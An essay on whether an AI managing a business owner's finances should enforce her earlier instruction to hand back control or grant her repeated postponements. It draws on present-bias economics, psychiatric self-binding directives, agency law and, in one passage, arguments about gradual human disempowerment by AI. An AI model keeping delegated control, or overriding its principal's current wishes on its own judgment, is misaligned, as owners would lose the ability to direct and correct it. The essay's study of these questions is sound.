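# Ulysses contracts and whether an AI should enforce a principal's earlier instruction to hand back control

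## What it means to bind yourself through an AI, and why return dates slip

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which someone asks another party to hold them to a decision and to ignore their own later attempt to cancel it. The other party has usually been a doctor, a bank or a friend, but it can now be an AI system. Suppose Anna, who owns a small firm, has a product to launch and no time for bookkeeping. In January she lets an AI run the firm's finances, including paying suppliers, chasing late invoices and moving cash between accounts. She tells it to return control to her on 1 March. On that day the AI has everything ready for her, but Anna asks it to carry on for another week.

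Anna is the AI's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In January she gave it a handback instruction, an instruction to return delegated control to the principal on a set date. On 1 March she sends a postponement request, which asks the AI to move the handback to a later date.

The example also assumes that the AI is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants it to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained the term this way on the podcast AXRP (2021), and his example of a misaligned system was one working at cross purposes to humanity. Anna's AI has no such aim, but in January she wanted one thing for 1 March, and now that the day has come she wants another. A newer instruction usually replaces an older one, but Anna may have given the handback instruction precisely to deal with the newer one.

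### Odysseus at the mast

The contract takes its name from Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, on his way home from Troy. The goddess Circe tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they are to tie him tighter. When he hears the song, he frowns and nods at the men to free him, but Perimedes and Eurylochus add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

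Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, defines a Ulysses contract as an arrangement in which one person gets another to agree in advance both to make her abide by her earlier intentions when the time comes and to ignore her if she then tries to withdraw the authorisation. Whether she has the authority to arrange this is a separate question, and for Franklin-Hall the answer depends on how well her earlier will expresses values she still holds. Odysseus needed both promises, because tying him up would have been useless if the crew had untied him as soon as he objected.

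A handback instruction by itself contains only the promise to act. Anna's becomes a Ulysses contract if she also told the AI to ignore any later request for more time, and a person setting a date in January may well not think to add that. An AI given only a date therefore has to work out whether Anna meant it as a plan, which she may revise, or as a restraint on herself.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" Homer makes this about as easy for them as it could be. Circe has described the temptation beforehand, the crew cannot hear the song, and the danger ends at a known place. It is also hard to think of anything Ulysses could learn at the mast that would give him a good reason to land. Anna's AI has far less to go on, because she could send the same message whether her bookkeeper resigned on 28 February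 or she just doesn't want to spend a day on the ledgers.

The two cases also differ in who ends up with control. The crew keep their word by restraining Odysseus against his wishes, whereas Anna's AI follows the January instruction by handing her accounts back against hers. Refusing her leaves her with more control than she asked for, which makes the refusal look less like a mutiny, though she may still be unhappy about it.

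### Why Anna asks for another week

Anna chose the date herself, but she may want to move it because she has learned something, or because of what economists call present bias. People give extra weight to burdens and benefits that fall now, compared with all later ones. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) illustrated this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggested that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of 1 April most of us would put the work off. Their example appeals to the reader's experience, but experiments show the same reversal. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, cites one by Read and van Leeuwen in which 74 per cent of people choosing a snack for the following week picked fruit over chocolate.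 When they chose for the same day, 70 per cent picked chocolate.

The usual model of this has two parameters, β and δ. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and Laibson later applied it to a single person's conflicts with herself. At time t she maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

where each u is her wellbeing in one period. The parameter δ is ordinary impatience, which shrinks each further period by the same proportion. The parameter β applies once, to everything that is not now. If β equals 1, this is the textbook model of discounting and she never reverses a plan merely because its date has arrived. If β is below 1, she does so in a particular way. When she compares two future dates, β multiplies both and cannot change their order. When the nearer date arrives, it escapes β and the other does not.

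Suppose Anna needs 10 hours to take back control, all on the day she does it, because she has to read through what the AI did, change the bank permissions and relearn the payment schedule. Each week of delay adds 2 hours of work later, for example at year-end, when she must explain to an auditor decisions she took no part in. If β is 0.8 and δ is 1, a later hour counts for 0.8 of an hour today, however much later it comes.

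| Anna takes control back on | Cost as she weighs it a month ahead | Cost as she weighs it on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| 8 March | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 15 March | 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 | 11.2 |

Only one figure differs between the two columns. A month ahead, being on time is the cheapest option, and Anna sincerely intends it. On the day, the cheapest option is to wait until next week, even though nothing about the firm has changed.

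More generally, let c be the cost of taking control back and L the loss from each week of delay. Anna postpones by a week when β(c + L) is less than c, which rearranges to

L < c(1 − β)/β

With c at 10 and β at 0.8, the right-hand side is 2.5 hours. She loses 2 hours a week, so she postpones. If she had been losing 3 hours a week, she would have taken the accounts back on time.

The 0.8 in Anna's example is rather close to the tipping point, which with her costs is 10/12, or about 0.83. Published estimates fall on both sides of it. Laibson's slides give 0.82 from an online experiment by Fedyk, in which participants actually did a tedious task, and 0.93 from a similar one by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, an earlier paper by Laibson, uses 0.7 as typical of the literature. Anna slips at Fedyk's figure but is punctual at 0.93.

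The threshold is that low partly because she has to ask for a whole week, and it takes less bias to want a shorter extension. If she could ask for one day at a time, she would lose only about 17 minutes per request. She would then put off the handover at any β below about 0.97, a range that includes all of these estimates.

### Why one week becomes six months

A handover one week late does little harm, but on 8 March Anna faces the same calculation again. The 2 hours she has already added to the year-end are lost whatever she does, so she is still choosing between 10 and 9.6. How she responds depends on how well she knows herself.

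A naive person, in the economists' sense, does not foresee her own present bias. On 1 March a naive Anna believes that she will take the accounts back on 8 March, because that seems to her plainly the right thing to do then. She is sincere when she asks the AI for only a week. But on 8 March she asks for another week, just as sincerely, and she keeps doing this every week. By 30 August she has made 26 requests and added 52 hours to the year-end, and she still has the original 10 hours to do.

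Anna's January and March selves really disagree about only one week of the delay. The other 25 weeks come from a bad forecast. Suppose that on 1 March someone had shown her that saying "one more week" would mean a handover on 30 August at the earliest. Even with her bias, she would have put the burden of that outcome at 0.8 × 62, or 49.6, against 10 for doing the job at once, and she would have got on with it. For most of the delay, then, an outsider who enforces her January plan is not siding with a prudent Anna against a self-indulgent one.

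A sophisticated person foresees her own present bias. She has the same β and feels the same reluctance, but she cannot assume that next week will be different. On 1 March, Anna has to predict what she will do on 8 March. If she would postpone again, waiting now means acting on 15 March at the earliest, which costs 11.2. Acting today costs 10, so she acts today. She waits only if she expects to act on 8 March, so she is never more than one week late. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin call the longest wait that a person would still prefer to acting now her maximum tolerable delay, which for Anna is one week.

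Waiting d weeks is worth it to Anna only if the total loss, d × L, stays below c(1 − β)/β, which is the 2.5 hours from the earlier condition. A sophisticated Anna applies this limit once to the entire handover, while a naive Anna in effect resets it every week. Large losses require repeated lapses, because O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a single episode of giving in to the present sets a person back by at most (1 − β)/β of the effort the task takes, or 2.5 hours for Anna's 10-hour task.

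Anna's sum is the same every week, but a naive person may keep delaying even when each delay means giving up more. In the best-known example from *Doing It Now or Later*, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that night's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half. The naive person goes to the first film because losing 3 now feels worse than losing 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. The same reasoning takes them to the second and third films, so they write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best one. The sophisticated person foresees these delays and writes the report on the second Saturday. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task requires an immediate sacrifice for a later reward, a small present bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones.

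Most people presumably fall somewhere between the two types. If Anna's true β is 0.8 but she believes it will be 0.84 from next week, she expects that waiting on 8 March will feel like 0.84 × 12, or 10.08, which is just worse than acting. She therefore waits now, expecting to act on 8 March, and does the same every week, exactly as a fully naive person would. Had she believed 0.82, she would have expected to be tempted again and would have been at most a week late. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some task that the person will put off for ever.

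Fedyk's experiment suggests that the errors are larger than that. Laibson reports that participants whose actual β was about 0.82 estimated other people's at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, so they recognized present bias in others but not in themselves.

The model simplifies real life, where outside deadlines limit delay and Anna might notice around the tenth request that her "next week" is no longer reliable. O'Donoghue and Rabin grant both points, but suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson to other tasks. A more serious difficulty comes from a direct test in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*. Cerrone and Lades (2017) sorted participants into types and had them do a real task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what the model implies. With only three dates, the experiment couldn't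 test whether repeated postponements add up to months of delay, but its result counts against assuming that a principal who knows her own weakness will be punctual.

Self-knowledge also affects who sets up a restraint. A fully naive person sees no reason to bind herself, because she expects to behave. Even a sophisticated person may decline, since a fixed date might fall on a bad day. Laibson gives the example of a task that takes $0 to $40 of effort depending on the day, and $20 on average, with a loss of $5 for every day it stays undone. At a β of 0.7, a sophisticated person would rather keep her freedom than commit to a date for this task. Partial naivety reduces the demand for commitment further, and so does even a modest charge for setting one up. The principals who would gain most from telling an AI to ignore their later requests are therefore the least likely to do so, and Anna's AI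 cannot take the absence of such a clause as a sign that she doesn't need one.

### From one firm to many

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, without any AI seizing power. In their view, aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the drift can happen while every system does what its local goals require. Anna's case is a small example. Her AI granted 26 genuine requests, and in August it still holds the control she had decided to take back in March. The main pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is competition, in which firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. Anna has no competitor, and ten hours of tedious work are enough to make her delay. *Why do we need social singularity?*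 (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Procrastination like Anna's can happen without such progress, though one firm's late handover is far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity.

Whether people should hand decisions over to AI at all became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect and often favour a transfer of authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported the reply of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. On a smaller scale, Anna opposes a permanent handover but is drifting into one anyway.

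### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three questions about what should happen on 1 March, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether Anna's January decision or the one she makes on the day has authority, and the economics does not settle it. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from what they call the long-run perspective, which gives every future period equal weight, but they concede that such comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences at different times conflict. Their model can show that a naive Anna is mistaken about what she will do in August, but not that she is wrong to want one more week.

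Another question is what the AI should do. Even if the January decision has authority, the AI should not necessarily stop paying suppliers at midnight while Anna protests, especially if it cannot tell whether she is resigning or just in a bad mood. And if the March decision has authority, the AI might still have a duty to remind her what she said in January, or to tell her how many times she has asked.

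The last is how the date can be changed. Anna could have settled this in January, before she had any reason to be reluctant. She might have told the AI to extend the arrangement only for certain reasons, only with her business partner's agreement, or only some days after she asks. The delay would matter because β makes a burden weigh more when it falls today. She could set such a rule without thinking that her January self knows best. She could regard herself as entirely free to change her mind in March and still want the change to take more than one message.

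## How psychiatric self-binding directives work

In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is called a self-binding directive. It is a document in which someone asks, while well, to be treated during a future episode of illness even if they refuse treatment at the time. It is usually part of a psychiatric advance directive, a broader set of written instructions about one's own care in a mental health crisis.

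Most of the discussion concerns bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania and depression come between periods of good health. Mania usually brings relentless energy, little need for sleep and a loss of inhibition and doubt. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a former electrician, P, who has gone into hospital about twenty times. During one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. When an episode starts, P resists treatment but seems too much in control for doctors to compel him. By the time they can, he has often done the damage. When he is well, he wishes they had come for him earlier.

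### One directive from start to finish

The first case report of someone using such a directive, *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026), appeared only in February 2026. It follows a woman in London whom the researchers call Jessica. She is in her fifties, has two children and has lived with bipolar disorder for several decades. She had been admitted to hospital four times, once compulsorily. She was about to start a new job and feared she would lose it if she had another manic episode.

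Jessica made a first draft online with an independent facilitator, then met her psychiatrist, the facilitator and a relative to complete it. They stopped when they noticed how low her mood was. She still had decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, but she was struggling to imagine that she would recover, and this was affecting her plans. They met again when she was better and added a note, in her own words, that she had been depressed and was now thinking more clearly.

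She listed her own signs of mania: spending a lot of money, not sleeping, having too much energy and inviting random people into her life. She wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became psychotically manic. She named two drugs she would probably accept in a crisis and warned against a third, olanzapine, because it makes her gain weight and she stops taking it when manic. She also described how she talks and behaves once she can no longer make decisions about treatment. Her psychiatrist added a formal assessment that she had capacity when she wrote the document. It went into her health record, with an alert for staff to read it, and copies went to her GP and family.

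The following year she relapsed. At first she stood by the document and worked out a plan with the staff, but as the mania grew she turned against it. She said she had written it while depressed, so they should disregard it and listen to what she wanted now. This was a fairly good argument, since the drafting had stopped because of depression. The staff could answer it only because the document already contained the note about her recovery and the psychiatrist's assessment.

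In England, two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a specialist social worker, must agree to a compulsory admission. One of the psychiatrists at Jessica's assessment used her document, and she was compulsorily admitted. Under Gergel and Owen's proposed scheme, a tribunal or court would then oversee the treatment, as it would for any other detained patient, and check that the hospital is respecting the directive.

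Almost a year later, when Jessica had recovered, she told the researchers that she still wanted staff to follow what she had written when well. She kept the self-binding part but now asked for the police to attend only if necessary. The assessment had frightened her, partly because so many people came into her home. She also replaced a crisis contact after a bereavement.

The case is encouraging, but it is only one, and the researchers picked it partly because Jessica relapsed while they could still interview her and was keen to tell her story. It's hard to say how much difference the document made. She dealt with at least 13 health professionals on the way to hospital, and only two of them used it, both from a team with colleagues on the research project. The others might well have detained her without it.

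### Why the signs alone are not enough

Jessica's list of signs did not by itself authorise anyone to treat her. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, call a directive capacity-sensitive if it overrides a refusal only when the person lacks capacity, and capacity-insensitive if it also overrides a refusal made with capacity. Gergel and Owen defend the capacity-sensitive form and describe how it should work. When the signs appear, the clinical team offers the treatment named in the directive. If the patient refuses, the team immediately assesses her capacity, using what she wrote about herself. Compulsory treatment can begin only if she lacks capacity. Otherwise her refusal stands, and she may also revise or revoke the directive.

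On this model the directive mainly supplies evidence. A doctor who has never met Jessica can't tell whether she is always this talkative. Mania also makes a general test of reasoning unreliable, because manic patients may argue fluently. They typically lose insight into being ill and the ability to apply to themselves information that they understand in the abstract. One study that Gergel and Owen cite found impaired capacity in 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. Patients often regain capacity in about a month. The proportion with impaired capacity could be much lower at the very start of an episode, when P wants help, because the people in the study were already ill enough to be admitted.

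P asks for compulsory admission "even if I seem to still have some control". But if the assessors decide that he has capacity, he goes home, and the directive fails to do what he wrote it for. Gergel and Owen answer that his list of signs would help assessors recognise the loss of capacity sooner, which in effect lowers the threshold for stepping in. That is plausible, but it relies heavily on the assessment being done well. A tired team might tick off the list and treat the result as a finding of incapacity.

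A capacity-insensitive directive avoids P's problem but creates a worse one. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner. A healthy person could show two of these in any December, and without an assessment of capacity, the procedure cannot distinguish that from a relapse.

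### What force the document has in law

The legal force of psychiatric advance directives varies greatly between jurisdictions. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) ranks eleven jurisdictions by this force. The Netherlands and Washington State rank near the top because their laws can hold patients to consent they gave in advance. In the Australian state of Victoria, directives guide treatment without binding anyone. England and Wales fall in between.

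Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, with a new statute in 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) summarise the conditions in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The person must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional who treats them, and an independent physician must assess their capacity. The directive must state the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, what the treatment should be, its maximum duration and when it must stop. Staff need legal authorisation before they can act on the directive, which can take more than four weeks, while a manic episode can escalate within days. Very few Dutch patients have a directive, and staff rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one.

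In England and Wales, a self-binding directive has no special legal status. The people who assessed Jessica considered her document but remained free to decide against it. The Mental Health Act 2025 changes this only slightly. Section 44 requires health bodies to arrange to tell people about "advance choice documents" and help them write one. Such a document can state a person's wishes about admission as well as treatment, so it could include Jessica's request. It applies only if she lacks capacity at the time, and section 44 does not oblige anyone to follow it.

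Services have also had little reason to hurry. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, and *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, a notice on a mental health law forum, lists the few sections that took effect that day or in February 2026. The list does not include section 44. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), the health minister Zubir Ahmed said in April 2026 that the year's priority was to update the Code of Practice, the official guidance on using the law. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, expects the first significant reforms to begin in 2028 and full implementation to take about a decade.

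German law makes advance directives binding on doctors, but any treatment against a patient's current wishes must still meet the general criteria for compulsion, so patients cannot set their own criteria. The German Civil Code also lets people revoke a directive at any time and without formalities. This is a sensible protection for an ordinary directive, but it would defeat a Ulysses contract if it applied during an episode, since Jessica's protest while manic would have cancelled the document just when she needed it. Gergel and Owen's scheme also allows revocation at any time, but only by someone who has capacity.

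### Who wants a directive, and whether it helps

The largest study of patients' views on self-binding directives is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to 20,134 people on its mailing list. Only 5.6 per cent, patients and carers combined, completed it, and 932 of them had bipolar disorder. Those 932 people answered a question about a "self-binding statement", in which a person says she wants staff to respect her care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Among them, 77 per cent thought it was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against.

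Among the 565 people who also gave a usable explanation, support was 82 per cent. But neutral respondents were much less likely to give one, so 77 per cent is the fairer figure. Even that may overstate support, because the question began by telling people that some think such a statement is a good idea, and it did not mention compulsory treatment. People on a charity's mailing list who finish a questionnaire about advance planning are presumably also keener on it than most.

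Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time. Among the 65 opponents, half worried about practical problems, such as a plan being out of date by the time anyone used it. Forty per cent said their thinking in a crisis is still valid, and the same proportion thought overruling them would be disrespectful or breach their rights. One opponent wrote that mania was a happy and productive time, and that no psychiatrist would believe this.

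In this survey, 36 per cent of the supporters who explained their view had experienced detention, against 25 per cent of the opponents, though one might expect people who have been through compulsory treatment to be the most hostile. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. It also found that 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance, and that 64 per cent had not done so.

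Interviews have produced similar findings. Scholten and colleagues compared studies carried out in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2021. In the German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), Potthoff, Finke and colleagues interviewed 17 patients, relatives and professionals and held a focus group with five researchers. In the Netherlands, van Melle and four colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals who had worked with one and a policy expert. In all three countries, participants valued earlier treatment and more control over it, but worried about finding the document in a crisis, interpreting it and keeping it up to date. They said little about problems discussed at length in the academic literature, such as whether an earlier self may bind a later one.

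The interviews don't show that those problems are unimportant. Van Melle and colleagues recruited patients through the professionals who treated them, and they acknowledge that people who had decided against a directive may see things differently. The researchers also recorded what people believe directives achieve, but did not measure whether a directive shortened a hospital stay or saved anyone's job.

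The measured outcomes come from a French trial of ordinary psychiatric advance directives, not self-binding ones. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) recruited 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been compulsorily admitted in the previous year. They randomly assigned 196 to be offered a peer worker's help with writing a directive. Peer workers have their own experience of mental illness, and services train and employ them to support others. The other 198 received usual care and could write a directive on their own.

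| Over 12 months | Offered a peer worker (196 people) | Usual care (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 107 (54.6%) | 14 (7.1%) |
| Used it in a crisis | 29 (14.8%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 70 (35.7%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Had a compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |

In administrative records covering every participant, the odds of a compulsory admission were 42 per cent lower among people offered a peer worker, after adjustment for differences between the groups (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 63 per cent). About as many people went into hospital in each group, so the main change was that more of those offered a peer worker went willingly. The cause is less clear, because only 29 people in the peer-worker group used their directive in a crisis, and the design cannot separate the effect of the document from that of several conversations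 with someone who had been through the same thing.

The trial is even less informative about a directive like Jessica's. Tinland and colleagues counted a compulsory admission as a bad outcome, which is reasonable for most psychiatric advance directives, but Jessica had asked for hers. Her directive failed by the trial's main measure, although it did roughly what she wanted. A trial of self-binding directives would need to measure something else, perhaps the money, jobs and relationships that people keep.

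### Objections and safeguards

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues collected the arguments for and against self-binding directives from 50 peer-reviewed articles, the earliest from 1981. Thirty-eight articles mention the patient's autonomy as a reason for the directives, and 26 as a reason against them. The reviewers included reasons that an article's author rejected, so these counts show how often an argument comes up, not how good it is. Only seven of the articles contained any empirical evidence.

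The disagreement about autonomy is partly about what the word means. It can mean living by one's own long-term plans, which Jessica's directive helped her do, or being able to do what one wants at the moment, which it prevented. Critics who use the second meaning sometimes cite John Stuart Mill, who held that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The reviewers point out that this objection applies mainly to capacity-insensitive directives. Under a capacity-sensitive directive, the patient never gives up a choice that she will have the capacity to make.

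The concern that patients may be pressured while drafting a directive is harder to answer. Ten of the articles raise it, and the people interviewed in the three countries shared it, unlike most of the fundamental worries in the academic literature. A psychiatrist who suggests a directive may also have the power to detain the patient without one, so the patient may not feel free to decline. Relatives have their own interests, and after several bad episodes they may want a document that brings the doctors in early. One respondent to the Bipolar UK survey who opposed the idea described their family as very controlling and feared being committed to the plan for ever.

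The usual safeguard against pressure is to include someone with no stake in the result. In *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*, Ruhr University Bochum's summary of the research for the public, Scholten recommends having a neutral party present when the directive is drafted. Opinions differ on whether to involve relatives. One Dutch psychologist told van Melle and colleagues that a relative and a professional can monitor each other. Gergel and Owen are wary of giving relatives a formal role, partly because a manic patient may turn against whoever holds it. They also argue that refusing everyone a directive for fear of pressure leaves patients still facing compulsory treatment on terms they had no part in setting. This seems right, though it supports careful drafting more than it supports trusting any particular directive.

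Eighteen articles discuss the difficulty of judging capacity. Clinicians can wrongly conclude that a patient has lost capacity, or fail to notice that she has. One Dutch patient's directive allows her "a bit of excitement", but she admitted that it is hard to say when that becomes the start of mania. Another patient recalled that her sister had phoned to report a relapse, though staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Supporters reply that a patient's own list of signs reduces the guesswork, and that clinicians who use a structured assessment agree with one another very well. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgements are correct.

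Some people object to coercion itself. The United Nations committee that monitors the disability rights convention wants to abolish both compulsory treatment and the assessment of mental capacity, so no safeguard could satisfy it. Others accept some coercion but want limits on it, such as the Dutch requirement to state a maximum duration, or independent review that is quick enough to be useful. Van Melle and colleagues propose that the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and that a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. Several of their interviewees said a directive can also make force unnecessary, because showing patients what they wrote sometimes persuades them to accept treatment.

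Scholten suggests that after the treatment, the patient, a relative and the doctor should meet to discuss whether it followed the directive, and change the document if it did not. Patients may well lose faith in directives if staff have ignored theirs. Two of 13 professionals had read Jessica's directive, which gave her some reason to lose faith, but she told the researchers that she was pleased anyone had looked at it.

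### What Anna can borrow

Anna could draft her instruction in almost the same way. In January she can write down, in her own words, what she expects to say on 1 March and how the AI should interpret it. If she suspects that she will blame the product launch, she can note that she knew about it when she chose the date. A later request based on the launch then contains no new information, much as the note about Jessica's recovery answered Jessica's claim that she had been depressed. Anna should also consider who is helping her write the instruction, because a supplier that charges for its AI by the month benefits more from a vague return date than a firm one. She might ask her accountant to read the terms.

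Revision and outside review carry over too. Once Anna has her accounts back, she can look at what went wrong and write a better instruction next time. For outside review, the Dutch example is a warning about delay. If the reviewer took four weeks to consider Anna's request and the AI kept running the accounts meanwhile, she would get a four-week postponement whatever the reviewer decided.

The trigger in Jessica's directive does not apply to Anna's case. Jessica's signs are evidence that she may have lost the ability to decide about her treatment, but Anna's request for another week is not evidence that she has lost the ability to decide about her accounts. Anna understands what she is asking for, can weigh it up and has said it clearly. Present bias may affect her judgment, but it affects most people's on most days, and nobody thinks that they all lack capacity. If Anna did become manic,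 giving her control of the firm's money on 1 March would probably be the worst thing the AI could do.

The model with the most support in psychiatry would, if anything, allow Anna's later request, because Gergel and Owen's rule lets anyone with capacity revise or revoke a directive, as Anna is doing. The Bipolar UK responses don't support a stricter rule for someone with capacity either, since nine in ten of the supporters who gave reasons said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. To hold her to 1 March, the AI would need a capacity-insensitive directive, the form that critics attack most. However, the AI would be using it to give a capable woman back her own bank accounts, which is far less severe than keeping someone in a locked ward for six weeks.

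## Whether the earlier or the later decision has authority

Anna was capable of deciding about her accounts both in January and on 1 March, so the psychiatric test can't be used to decide which of her two decisions has authority. Philosophers and judges have proposed other tests. How well these work depends a lot on why Anna changed her mind, so it helps to imagine three versions of her, each with a different reason.

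Three versions of Anna send the AI the same message in March. Tired Anna knows nothing that she didn't know in January, but she can't face ten hours of ledgers. Informed Anna was relying on her bookkeeper to help with the handover, and the bookkeeper resigned on 28 February. Converted Anna thought in January that an owner ought to know where the money goes. After two months working on the new product, she thinks her time belongs there, and she no longer minds who keeps the books.

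### Why the later decision might win

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that anyone who can bind can also release, so nobody can have an obligation that he owes only to himself. He was explaining why a sovereign need not obey his own laws, but the argument also applies to promises, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If Anna promises herself that she will take the accounts back, she both makes and receives the promise, so she can release herself whenever she likes, and the promise hardly seems to create an obligation.

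That last step does not follow. A friend who has lent you £50 can cancel the debt at any moment, but you owe her the money until she does. Anna might likewise owe herself punctuality until she decides to release herself, and forgetting the date would not count as deciding. A promise to oneself can therefore make sense, but it gives the AI no reason to refuse Anna, because asking for another week looks very much like releasing herself. If the AI agreed with Anna in January to hand over on time, she can release it from that agreement too.

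In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, the law professor Bagchi (2018) defends changing one's mind as valuable in itself. Bagchi accepts the usual view that the power to bind ourselves gives us more say over our lives, but thinks its admirers overlook that a commitment puts older plans and values ahead of newer ones. People make commitments with incomplete information and keep thinking afterwards. Bagchi calls the ability to act on those later thoughts persistent agency, and argues that we have the same reasons to value it as to value the power to promise.

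This is a good defence of informed Anna and an even better one of converted Anna. Bagchi extends it to someone like tired Anna, arguing that a breach that looks like a momentary failure of will probably reflects some underlying ambivalence, and that reasons the person once thought outweighed may seem stronger now. Perhaps Anna never much wanted to do her own books. The AI should take that possibility seriously, but ambivalence doesn't explain the timing. In the snack experiment that Laibson cites, most people chose fruit for next week and chocolate for today. Second thoughts alone might have narrowed fruit's lead, but they would not have given chocolate a large lead.

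Bagchi also considers two replies by the philosopher Dori Kimel. The first is that people can build exceptions into a promise. Bagchi answers that people with no doubts, like naive Anna, will not add exceptions, and that "unless I change my mind" cannot be an exception because it would leave nothing to promise. Kimel's second reply is that whoever holds a promise should usually release the other person if keeping it turns out to be especially burdensome. Bagchi answers that this duty helps only people whose reasons look good from the outside. Informed Anna has such a reason, but converted Anna's is harder for anyone else to see.

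Bagchi acknowledges that none of this entitles people to make others bear the burden of their changes of mind. But a late handover mainly harms Anna, so hers is nearly the easiest case in which to justify leniency.

Courts apply a similar rule to agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. In *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016), an Australian winemaker had used an English company to sell its wine and collect payment. When the English company became insolvent, two retailers still owed about A$875,000, and the winemaker withdrew the company's authority to collect it. The UK Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal. Lord Sumption restated the general rule that a principal can revoke an agent's authority even if their contract calls it irrevocable. The agent may claim damages but must stop acting. An agent can make commitments that bind the principal and owes her loyalty in return,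 and courts do not force people to stay in such a relationship.

Anna could use this rule to cancel an instruction to ignore her. It is less help in making the AI stay, because it lets principals take authority back, and on 1 March Anna wants the AI to keep it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law, an agent's authority ends when the two sides agreed it would. Anna would have to grant it again, which she can do with a message. But the section that lets a principal revoke authority at any time also lets the agent resign at any time, whatever they agreed. A human bookkeeper in the AI's place could hand over the files on 1 March and leave. An AI is not a person in law, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that declining to carry on is different from defying her.

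The main exception protects an agent who holds authority as security, for instance for a debt. Wanting to keep earning commission is not enough, so a supplier that bills Anna monthly could not insist on staying. US law extends the exception to powers that protect a third person. Nobody but Anna has such an interest in the 1 March date, though her bank would if it had made that date a condition of a loan.

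### A promise to a younger man

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known case on the other side, which Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reproduces. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for her consent "only as his corrupted later self". She promises, but his ideals eventually fade and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

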